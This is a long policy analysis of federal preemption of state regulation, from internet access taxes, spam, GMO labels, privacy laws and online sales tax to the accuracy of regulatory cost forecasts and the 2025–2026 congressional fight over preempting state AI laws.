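Thirteen states taxed the monthly fee for internet access when Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in October 1998. The act, sponsored by Cox and Wyden, who had also sponsored Section 230, imposed a three-year ban on new taxes on internet access and on any taxes that treated online sales worse than the same sales in shops. The thirteen states could keep their taxes for the time being. Congress wanted to prevent a patchwork of "unpredictable and overly burdensome" taxes that would slow the internet's growth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021).

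Congress originally meant its ban on internet access taxes to last only while a commission studied the issue, as GAO's *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (2006) explains. The commission reported in 2000 but lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress then extended the ban eight times, once for only 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*. Congress let the ban lapse in November 2003 and restored it retroactively more than a year later, as Maguire and Noto (2005) note in *Internet Taxation*. The restored version covered DSL, a faster connection that some states had begun to tax as a telephone service. In February 2016, after a 75 to 20 Senate vote reported by The Tax Adviser, Congress made the ban permanent and gave the states that still taxed access until June 2020 to stop.

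The ban outlasted its term partly because its supporters could describe its expiry as a tax increase. The American Action Forum's *The Cost of an Internet Access Tax* (2014) warned that letting it lapse could cost consumers $14.7 billion a year if states taxed internet access as heavily as wireless phone service. An official of the National Taxpayers Union predicted a $7 billion increase, using an estimate by Michael Mazerov of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposed the ban. Mazerov objected in The Washington Times (2014) that his figure was the maximum states could collect. States would first have to vote for the taxes, and few officials wanted to. Still, members of Congress who let the ban lapse risked blame for any tax that followed.

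The exemption for existing taxes turned out to be temporary. One supporter of the permanent ban said on the House floor that 16 years had been "time enough" for states with such taxes to change their tax codes, according to the Congressional Record (2014). An opinion article in The Hill, *Congress poised to slam states on Internet access charges*, accused Congress of breaking its 1998 understanding with the states.

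It is hard to say how much the ban cost the states. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey in which the seven states still taxing internet access collected a total of $563 million a year, which is roughly what they stood to lose. Mazerov estimated that the other states were giving up another $6.5 billion a year, but only if every state and locality would otherwise have applied its sales tax. This larger loss cannot be determined, because several states had dropped their taxes voluntarily and California had passed its own ban.

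Because thirteen states kept their taxes, researchers could also test whether such taxes held the internet back. In another 2006 study, GAO compared places in states with and without a tax and found no statistically significant difference in whether companies offered broadband. The estimate did point toward less broadband where there was a tax, and the study recorded only whether a state had a tax, so it could have missed a small effect. On this evidence, the prediction that state taxes would slow the internet's spread is *not borne out*.

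Congress never replaced the state access taxes with a federal one, so preemption here meant no tax at all. Congress also left courts to decide what the ban covered. In 2013, Illinois's highest court struck down a tax-collection rule aimed at online advertising, but in 2019 a lower court there let Chicago apply its 9 percent amusement tax to streaming services. The 2026 House proposal on AI has the same three-year term that this ban began with, though one case can't show that every short ban will become permanent.

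### Spam: a weaker federal law, just in time

By late 2003 more than 35 states had passed laws against spam, or unsolicited commercial email, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2004). Some of the laws conflicted. California required the subject line of an adult advertisement to begin with "ADV:ADLT," while Pennsylvania required "ADV-ADULT." Senders couldn't easily sort their lists by state, because an email address doesn't show where its owner lives.

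California then passed a stricter law, due to take effect on January 1, 2004. It would have banned commercial email to anyone who had neither agreed to receive it nor done business with the sender (an opt-in rule), and recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message. The legislature had found that spam made up about 40 percent of American email, and a research firm expected spam to cost American businesses more than $10 billion in 2003, according to FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*.

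Marketers lobbied Congress to preempt at least the most disruptive parts of the California law before it took effect (Archie 2003, *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1*). President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, and it took effect on the day the California law would have. The federal law lets companies email anyone until that person opts out. It displaced state laws written specifically for spam but left general laws on trespass, contracts and fraud in place (Congressional Research Service 2004). States could also still punish false or deceptive email. The federal law gave recipients no right to sue under it.

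The act solved the labeling conflict. In 2004 the FTC required one nationwide warning on sexually explicit email, in place of the states' different ones. But the act did not reduce spam. The filtering company MX Logic found in 2004 that only about 3 percent of the unsolicited commercial email it sampled complied with the act. By 2009 spam made up almost 90 percent of all email, according to the security company MessageLabs. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers brought dozens of cases in the first two years, but many spammers hid their identities or worked abroad. As of 2024, the largest civil penalty the FTC had won under the act was $2.95 million.

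People see far less spam than they used to, mainly because of filters. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of it. The amount sent is a better measure of the law's effect, because filters act only on messages already sent. Spam's share of email had fallen to about half by 2015, but the law had hardly changed since 2003. The sudden drop with the clearest cause came in November 2008, when two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled networks of hijacked computers. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once, then recovered over the following months as spammers found other hosts.

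The prediction that a uniform federal law would curb spam did not come true. No one can know whether California's law would have done better. It too would have had trouble reaching criminals abroad, but it would probably have changed the behavior of ordinary companies. After Canada adopted an opt-in rule in July 2014, the security company Cloudmark measured a 29 percent fall in the email Canadians received. That figure includes mail from legitimate businesses, so people may have wanted some of the missing messages.

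In 2003 marketers objected to both the patchwork of state laws and the strictness of California's opt-in rule. They could have followed that rule nationwide by asking everyone's permission first, but that would have ended most unsolicited marketing. Congress gave them a uniform rule that was also weaker, though it could have provided uniformity without weakening the rule. The act did not end all differences among states. In 2025 Washington State's highest court broadly interpreted the state's ban on misleading subject lines in a case against the clothing chain Old Navy, and shoppers then sued many other retailers.

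### Vermont's four weeks of labels

Vermont began requiring labels on food "produced with genetic engineering" on July 1, 2016. Food companies predicted that a patchwork of state labels would raise grocery bills. A study for the Corn Refiners Association, whose members make corn syrup, put the increase at $1,050 per household a year nationwide. Consumers Union, which supported labels, commissioned a review that put the cost at $2.30 per person a year.

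These figures differ so much because the industry study assumed companies would replace genetically modified ingredients to avoid the label, while the other review assumed they would print a few more words on the package. Several of the largest companies, including General Mills and Campbell, announced that they would label their products nationwide. Printing separate packages for a state of about 625,000 people made little sense, so in practice Vermont had set a national rule.

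Some companies did change ingredients or withdraw products. Hershey switched from beet sugar, which in the United States comes almost entirely from genetically modified plants, to cane sugar. One supermarket chain listed about 3,000 products it expected to lose in Vermont, at least temporarily. But nobody seems to have measured a general rise in grocery prices. President Barack Obama signed the law preempting Vermont's on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's took effect, and Vermont had given shops until January 2017 to sell packages already in stock. The forecast of higher grocery bills is *undecidable*, though its main assumption looks wrong for companies that only added labels.

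Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, provided a better test of the fear that labels would alarm shoppers. They compared attitudes in Vermont with those in the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared. The surveys covered more than 7,800 people from 2014 to 2017, according to the University of Vermont. Opposition to genetically engineered food rose slightly elsewhere but fell in Vermont, and they estimated that labeling had reduced it by 19 percent. One possible reason is that a label gives people a sense of control, which makes a risk feel smaller.

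Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist, had expected the opposite, as he admits in his blog post *GMO labels*. That makes the result more credible, but the evidence has weaknesses. Only one state had labels, so anything else that changed Vermonters' opinions at the time would look like an effect of labeling. The two surveys also asked different questions. Vermonters rated how much they supported or opposed the food, while the national survey asked how concerned people were, according to Purdue University's *Ag economists*. Both surveys measured opinions rather than purchases, but a later study of supermarket sales by Aaron Adalja and colleagues found that Vermont's labels had no direct effect on demand for the labeled products. The evidence does not support the prediction that labels would frighten people.

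Congress had told USDA to write a national standard, but companies did not have to follow it until January 1, 2022. Until then, for nearly five and a half years, federal law stopped Vermont from enforcing its labeling requirement and required no label in its place. Anyone who wanted to know whether a food was genetically modified had to rely on what companies chose to disclose.

The national standard is also weaker. It uses the less familiar word "bioengineered," and USDA let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone. USDA also exempted highly refined ingredients, such as most sugar and oil from modified crops, if tests cannot detect altered genetic material in them. Retailers and advocacy groups sued. In September 2022 a federal judge in California ruled the phone-code option unlawful because USDA's own research had shown that many shoppers would struggle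 to use it. He left the option in place while the department rewrote the rule. In October 2025 an appeals court held that USDA had also been wrong to exempt highly refined food.

### The trillion-dollar estimate for privacy laws

California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018, giving people the right to see and delete the data companies hold about them and to stop its sale. Virginia and Colorado followed in 2021. In January 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, predicted that fifty such laws would cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) cited the figure that week when it called for a federal law.

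Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, arrived at it in four steps.

1. They counted each state's privacy restrictions. To that count they added a fraction of every other state's restrictions, depending on the other state's share of national business in consumer products, consumer finance and advertising. If a state with a tenth of that business adopts ten restrictions, every other state's score rises by one.
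2. They multiplied each score by a measure of how much an industry uses data, for which they used its spending on software per worker.
3. They compared the results with industry earnings from 2003 on, controlling for the size of each state's economy, the year and the industry. Each additional restriction went with earnings about 0.39 percent lower.
4. They assumed that 32 states would have privacy laws by the fifth year and all fifty by the fifteenth, with strict laws counting as ten restrictions, medium ones as four and mild ones as two.

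California's law counted as ten restrictions, so the model reduced the state's $1.19 trillion in business earnings by 3.9 percent, or about $46 billion a year. It added $32 billion in costs for companies in other states. For all fifty states, the out-of-state cost was $98 billion in the fifth year and $112 billion in the fifteenth. Ten years at that level would total a little over $1 trillion, but the first ten years would probably cost less, because fewer states would have laws at the start.

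The biggest problem is in the first step, where the model counts restrictions regardless of whether they differ. Fifty identical state laws would produce the same out-of-state cost in the model as fifty contradictory laws of equal length. The model therefore can't measure what a patchwork adds, which is the cost of the differences. Castro and colleagues are right that even small differences in definitions require lawyers and engineers, but their model doesn't measure those differences.

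The third step is also weak. States that passed more privacy restrictions may have had lower earnings in some industries for other reasons, and the model does not separately control for lasting differences between states. Castro and colleagues support their $46 billion figure by comparing it with a $55 billion estimate prepared for California's attorney general, which they describe as annual. But the $55 billion was the initial cost of complying, so the two numbers do not match as well as they appear to. It was also a forecast, made before the law took effect.

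ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) presents that total as the extra cost compared with a single federal law. How much a federal law would save depends on what it requires. In a separate report that August, ITIF (2022) estimated that a national law modeled on Europe's would cost $122 billion a year and a narrower one $6 billion. ITIF's fifty-state total, including costs inside each state, was $239 billion a year. By these numbers, replacing fifty state laws with the European-style law would save $117 billion a year, and choosing the narrower law instead would save another $116 billion. The two reports used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about half the possible saving comes from less regulation rather than from having a single law.

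States have adopted laws more slowly than the model assumed, and the laws are more alike than critics feared. Nineteen states had general privacy laws by the end of 2025. Most followed Virginia's, giving people similar rights to see, correct and delete their data and to refuse targeted advertising. Most also left enforcement to the state attorney general. The similarities made compliance easier, because a company could build one system for handling requests and use it everywhere. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the main rights in California's law to customers nationwide.

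State privacy laws still differ in some ways. California's law covers employees' data, and Maryland's, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data even when the customer agrees. A company can usually comply by applying the strictest rules everywhere, but it may lose revenue in states with looser ones. No one appears to have measured how much the differences between state laws cost American companies, separately from the general cost of protecting privacy, so the trillion-dollar prediction is *undecidable*. The prediction that states would write widely conflicting laws is *not borne out* so far.

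In 2022 a House committee approved a federal privacy bill 53 to 2. It would have preempted most state privacy laws, and Californians objected that it would weaken theirs. The bill never reached a floor vote.

### Online sales tax after *Wayfair*

Until 2018, a state could not make a seller collect sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Customers were supposed to pay the tax themselves and almost never did. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, the Supreme Court dropped the physical-presence rule. The majority acknowledged that collecting tax nationwide could burden small businesses, but it expected affordable software to help and noted that Congress could legislate.

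All 45 states with a sales tax soon required out-of-state sellers to collect it. GAO's *Remote Sales Tax* (2022) describes how much the rules varied. Most states exempted sellers with less than $100,000 in sales there, but 22 of them also counted transactions, so a company selling $5 items could have to collect tax after 200 sales worth $1,000. California and Texas set the limit at $500,000. States also differed on whether tax-exempt sales counted toward the limit and over what period they measured sales. In addition, 10,000 to 12,000 local governments had their own sales taxes, including 70 in Colorado that ran theirs separately.

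Sellers had warned of these costs before the ruling. At a Senate hearing in 2019, one senator recalled that a 2017 GAO report had predicted expenses for software, research and audits. Five years after that report, GAO found that businesses had incurred all three. One business with about $20 million in annual receipts paid $8,000 for tax software and $43,000 to connect it to its other systems. Another, with receipts of about $40 million, found an error in its software code, filed at least 350 amended returns and spent almost $250,000 beyond the tax it owed. Some sellers stopped selling into certain states or limited their sales there.

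Small businesses had the most trouble because they were less likely to already have tax specialists or the right software. About three-quarters of the online and mail-order sellers in federal employment data had fewer than five workers. GAO interviewed only 14 businesses and did not estimate the total cost of compliance, so we know the costs were real but can't compare the total with the roughly $30 billion in tax that states collected from remote sellers in 2021.

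States removed part of the burden themselves. Nearly all of them made marketplaces such as Amazon and Etsy collect the tax for their sellers, and about half of the $30 billion came in that way. This helped small sellers but also gave them a reason to depend on the marketplaces. One business told GAO that it now sold only through marketplaces, to avoid the cost and risk of tax software. Twenty-four states belong to an agreement, begun in 2000, that standardizes definitions and offers some sellers free software. The tax lawyer Joseph Bishop-Henchman told a Senate committee that 22 states had dropped or softened the transaction test by September 2024. South Dakota, whose law the Court had upheld as a model, was one of them.

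This convergence was slow and incomplete. Louisiana still had 64 local tax authorities in 2022 because in 2021 voters had rejected a plan to combine their collections. GAO asked Congress to consider working with the states to set nationwide limits. In 2024 Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, drafted ideas for simplifying the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Finance Member Offers Post-Wayfair Plan for Remote Sellers* (2024). Congress has not replaced the differing state and local rules. The prediction that differing sales taxes would burden small sellers is *borne out*.

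### Which differences cost money

Complying with state sales tax rules is expensive because no single procedure satisfies every state. A seller can't charge every customer the highest rate in the country, and even if all the rates were equal, it would still have to register, file returns and face audits in each state. A food company, however, can print one label that meets every state's rules, and a website can give everyone the same privacy rights. For those companies, the main burden is that the strictest large state, or even a small one like Vermont, may set the rule for the whole country. That objection is fair because people in the other states had no vote on the rule, but it concerns how strict the rule is and who made it rather than differences among the states.

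The evidence therefore partly supports the claim that differing state rules impose heavy costs. The claim is strongest for rules that require separate paperwork or that contradict each other, as the old spam labels did, and weakest where states copy one another.

Congress acted first where large companies faced a deadline, although the evidence of duplicated costs was strongest for small online sellers. It preempted California's spam law two weeks before the law took effect and Vermont's food labeling law four weeks after. Small online sellers have been waiting for Congress to act since 2018. They are harder to organize than food manufacturers, and the states have billions of dollars in revenue to defend.

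## How accurate forecasts of regulatory cost and of harm have been

One forecast about drone jobs or state privacy laws can't show how often such predictions are wrong. To look for a pattern, economists have compared officials' cost estimates for dozens of rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with what companies later paid. Researchers have checked warnings of harm less often, and the results are harder to interpret.

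### Predicted and actual costs

Since 1981, US agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules in advance, but they rarely check those estimates later. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) identifies 28 rules for which someone had calculated the cost afterward, most of them from EPA or OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The paper counts a forecast as accurate if it came within 25 percent of the later figure. By that test, regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. The other 11 forecasts were accurate or impossible to classify.

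The total cost of a rule is the unit cost (per factory, car or worker) multiplied by the number affected. EPA and OSHA underestimated the unit cost about as often as they overestimated it, and they misjudged the number affected more often than the unit cost. According to an earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens cost far less than expected mainly because companies did not fully comply. Noncompliance lowers a rule's cost, but it also means the rule protects fewer workers than officials promised.

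Unforeseen inventions also lowered costs. In 1986, when EPA estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the substitute HFC-134a. From 1991, most new American car air conditioners used it. Regulators can't easily count on such inventions, because they often have to show that companies can comply with methods that already exist. Harrington and colleagues add that companies looked for alternatives during the two years EPA spent writing the rule. If EPA had acted at once, the cost might have been closer to its first estimate.

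Regulators also get much of their data from the companies they plan to regulate. Those companies protest when a cost estimate is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high. The companies' own forecasts seem to be less accurate than the regulators'. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that used largely industry forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. Harrington and colleagues object that some of these comparisons are with a later forecast rather than with what companies spent.

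Simpson also summarizes a 2005 review by the White House Office of Management and Budget and a 2006 review of British rules by Michael MacLeod and colleagues. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) adds newer American cases.

| Review of regulators' cost forecasts | Forecasts | Too high | Within 25 percent | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 11 (includes unclear cases) | 3 |
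| Office of Management and Budget | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

These reviews are less independent than they look. The Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, and five of the six overestimates in Morgenstern's review concern efficiency standards for household appliances.

In Morgenstern's most striking case, EPA underestimated the cost of its renewable fuel standard, which required fuel companies to use growing amounts of biofuel. The agency expected producers to make much of it from grasses and farm waste, but the new production plants were not ready on time. In 2013 and again in 2014, the price of the credits that companies trade to comply implied a cost as much as 1,400 percent above EPA's forecast. That figure is an upper limit, and speculation probably inflated it, but average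 prices also implied costs well above the forecast. Officials can therefore overestimate costs by ignoring technical progress or underestimate them by counting on too much of it.

Simpson, an economist at EPA, warns against concluding that regulators are biased. Suppose an agency forecasts that each of ten rules will cost $100 million. Nine end up costing $70 million, and the tenth costs $370 million. The agency overestimated nine of the ten costs, but its forecasts were right on average. Simpson could find only 18 rules with usable before-and-after cost totals, and a statistical test on them did not detect a bias. But the forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times as much. He concludes that inaccuracy may be a bigger problem than bias.

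*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) helps explain why. For 10 of the 13 large EPA rules in the study, companies complied differently than EPA had expected. When EPA limited toxic emissions from car factories' paint shops, for instance, most carmakers changed the paint instead of installing equipment to clean the exhaust. Fraas and colleagues could compare predicted and actual total costs for only three rules. Two had probably cost less than EPA predicted and one about as much, which was too little evidence for a general conclusion.

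### Warnings of harm

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency in 2013, tested a claim that critics of precaution often make, that it leads governments to act on false alarms. Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms it examined qualified. Most of the 88 came from a few writers who criticize health scares. A case qualified only if a government had regulated the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence," meaning 67 percent or more, that the danger did not exist.

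- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and some died as a result.
- In 1971 USDA pushed for extra corn planting because it expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before.
- From 1977 the sweetener saccharin had to carry a cancer warning because it caused bladder tumors in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not have this effect in people.
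- The FDA was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs, although international reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat.

Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product. The other two tell us little about whether regulators hold back new technology.

The figure of four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner classified about a third of the cases as real risks and another third as undecided. They excluded others because no government had acted, including the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Excluding that claim makes sense in a study of regulation, but a count of mistaken public warnings should include it. They also left mobile phones undecided, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between phone use and brain cancer, so some of the undecided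 cases may turn out to be false alarms too.

Hansen and Tickner judged the cases themselves, and the report that contains their chapter favors precaution. Another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, blames opposition to the precautionary principle partly on "vested interests." The review first appeared in a journal as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the review used questionable criteria and labeled highly uncertain risks "real." Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

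That objection weakens the count of real risks more than the count of false alarms. Critics of regulation had supplied most of the list, and they presumably chose the clearest examples. The European Environment Agency had also asked industry representatives for examples for an earlier report, published in 2001, and received none it considered suitable. If governments often regulated dangers that did not exist, their critics should have been able to name more than four clear cases.

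Officials have been less reliable at predicting how much good a rule will do. Morgenstern compared 18 forecasts of rules' benefits or effectiveness with the results and found 10 too high, 6 too low and 2 accurate. After EPA limited pollution from pulp and paper mills, chloroform emissions fell about as much as the agency had predicted. Emissions of some other toxic gases fell by only about half as much, and emissions of soot and dust did not fall significantly.

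Very few studies compare costs with benefits after a rule takes effect. *Regulatory Policy*, a review of such studies, found only five federal rules with both later estimates of costs and a reasonably good measure of benefits. All five came from the agency that regulates car safety.

### What rules have done to innovation

These cost studies mostly measure what companies spend to comply. Rules can also keep companies from developing new products, a loss that Thierer calls "unseen" and that agencies don't estimate. Researchers have tried to measure this loss by studying the effects of a French labor law and a European privacy law.

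A French company that reaches 50 employees takes on extra obligations, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with its staff. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses that threshold to test whether regulation discourages innovation. If a company with 48 employees invents something and grows, it soon has to pay for those obligations, while a company with 20 can grow for some time without them. Any discouragement to innovate should therefore be strongest in companies just below 50 employees.

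Aghion and colleagues found that the share of companies that innovate dropped sharply just under the threshold. Companies there also responded less when demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. According to ITIF (2021), the data covered patent applications by more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007.

Estimating the effect on the whole country required an economic model. A working version of the study put innovation about 5.4 percent below what it would have been without the extra obligations. The loss was confined to small improvements on existing technology. The Cato Institute's brief on the study explains that a company willing to risk crossing the 50-employee threshold will aim for an invention big enough to take it well past that size.

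The comparison of companies near the threshold is convincing, but the obligations concern labor, not the safety or use of a technology. Part of the loss comes from imposing all the obligations at one company size, and lawmakers could avoid that part by phasing them in as companies grow. Patents miss many innovations, especially in software. The 5.4 percent figure also depends on the model, because companies far above or below the threshold provide no direct comparison.

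The evidence on apps concerns a digital rule, but the research design is weaker. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and required app developers to get permission for many uses of personal data, such as targeting advertisements. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It also used a market model to estimate that the law would eventually reduce both app use and consumer benefit by about a third.

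Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), pointed out that the study had no control group and lacked a key variable. They argued that it probably overestimated how many apps left because of the law. Google also began requiring new apps to work with a recent version of Android in August 2018, so a comparison of apps before and after May 2018 can't easily separate the effects of Google's rules from those of Europe's.

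A count of lost apps also doesn't show what they were worth. Many of those that disappeared probably had few users. But a large fall in the number of new apps probably prevents some successes, because nobody knows in advance which ones will become popular. The estimate of a one-third loss to consumers tries to account for this, but it depends on the disputed claim that the law caused the fall. It also leaves out the value of privacy, although European apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. The prediction that privacy law would reduce the number of apps is *partly borne out*, because the number fell but the law's share of the decline is uncertain.

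### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that digital regulation is not the main reason Europe has produced so few large technology companies. She emphasizes four other causes:

- **A fragmented market.** The EU has 27 countries and 24 official languages, and national laws still differ, so a start-up cannot expand across Europe as easily as an American company can expand across the United States.
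- **Capital.** European companies depend more on bank loans, which suit businesses with buildings and machines to offer as security. Venture capital, which suits risky start-ups, is scarcer.
- **Bankruptcy law.** In some European countries, a failed founder could spend many years repaying debts. In 2019 the EU told its members to let honest entrepreneurs clear their debts within three years.
- **Immigration.** The United States has attracted more foreign founders and engineers. In 2022 the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, found that immigrants had helped found 55 percent of America's private start-ups worth at least $1 billion.

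The timing supports her, at least for recent laws. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets years before GDPR took effect, so the fall in new apps measured in the app study can't explain how Europe fell behind. GDPR also applies to American apps offered to Europeans, so it doesn't burden European developers alone. But if the law caused even part of the fall in new apps, regulation does reduce innovation somewhat, whatever else holds Europe back.

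Europe also had digital rules before GDPR, including a 1995 data protection directive, the kind of law that Chander blames for holding back European start-ups. Scarce capital, one of Bradford's causes, may itself be partly a result of regulation. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that venture deals for European technology companies fell relative to American ones after GDPR took effect, though their study covers only the short run.

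Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission supports parts of both accounts. Like Bradford, Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed shallow capital markets and a fragmented market. But he also counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and complained of the burden on small companies.

The claim that recent digital laws caused Europe's lag is *not borne out*, because the lag began before those laws. How much the older laws contributed is *undecidable*, because Europe had all these disadvantages at once. Bradford defends regulation, but her point about the fragmented market is also an argument against a patchwork of rules.

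### A starting estimate for a new forecast

Based on the two largest reviews, a regulator's forecast of what companies will spend to comply has roughly a 40 to 50 percent chance of being too high by more than a quarter, and a 10 to 30 percent chance of being too low by that much. Simpson's forecasts ranged from a fifth of the later figure to 11 times as much, so looking at how companies would comply makes more sense than correcting every forecast by the same percentage. The actual cost is more likely to fall below the forecast if companies may choose their own method, and more likely to exceed it if the rule depends on a technology that nobody yet produces in quantity.

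An industry forecast deserves a larger discount, though Hodges's 12 cases are too few and too uneven to show how large. These odds don't apply directly to forecasts about jobs or the whole economy, such as AUVSI's for drones or ITIF's for state privacy laws.

Estimates of lost innovation can't be usefully averaged because they measure different things. The French estimate is about 5 percent of a country's innovation, and the European one is half of all new apps. It is reasonable to expect a costly rule to prevent some new products, but a figure for the loss is hard to accept without a comparison group.

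Hansen and Tickner's list is the best available starting point for judging forecasts of harm. They classified roughly 29 cases as real, 29 as undecided and 4 as false alarms. False alarms make up about one in eight of the settled cases, and would make up slightly more than half of all the cases if every undecided one turned out to be false. Critics had picked these cases as likely false alarms, so the share among all regulated dangers should be lower. A reasonable starting assumption is that a danger a government has chosen to regulate is probably real, but that the rule will prevent less of it than officials predict. Most warnings never lead to regulation, and nobody appears to have collected enough of these warnings to estimate how often they are right.

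## The arguments over preempting state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

People on both sides of the fight over state AI laws make forecasts about compliance costs, lost innovation and future harm, but a forecast about one bill may not apply to another. Since 2025, Congress has considered a ten-year ban on almost all state AI rules, a three-year ban on one type of rule, and a permanent ban covering three subjects.

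### From a ten-year ban to the FRONTIER Act

The ban that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI, but not laws that make AI easier to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters offered to shorten the ban from ten years to five, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Supporters then tried to add it to the annual defense bill. In December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), and lawmakers left it out, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

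President Trump acted without Congress that month. His Executive Order 14365 created an AI Litigation Task Force and a process for discouraging and challenging state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the advocacy group that sued over drone privacy, also argues. In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard.

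The administration's first court challenge was to a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" by organizations that use AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the law violates equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. On April 27, a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

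Colorado's attorney general joined the motion to suspend the deadlines, and the judge granted it without finding the law invalid. HR Dive (2026) reports that under the order, xAI need not make its request until 28 days after Colorado writes rules for the law or replaces it. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a compromise bill that drops the law's bias audits and disclosures and moves its start to January 2027. The administration, which had failed to get a nationwide delay from Congress, therefore got one in Colorado with the state's agreement.

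Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the three-year proposal in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. They called it the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, moved her to support the bill.

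On July 23 the two of them and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill, it will expire in early January 2027.

Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Axios had predicted in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own plan instead of Trahan's. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Supporters of preemption could also try again to add it to the annual defense bill.

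### What the two 2026 bills would displace

Press accounts sometimes confuse the June draft with H.R. 9925. For example, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) attributes a three-year limit to the "Frontier AI Act," though that limit is in the June draft. H.R. 9925 would preempt state law permanently but on fewer subjects.

| | June 2026 draft | H.R. 9925 |
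|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| What states keep | General laws, common-law remedies, rules on using or deploying AI | General laws, most rules on using or deploying AI, protection of minors, rules for state agencies' own AI |
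| Who needs a licensed outside assessor | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Federal whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

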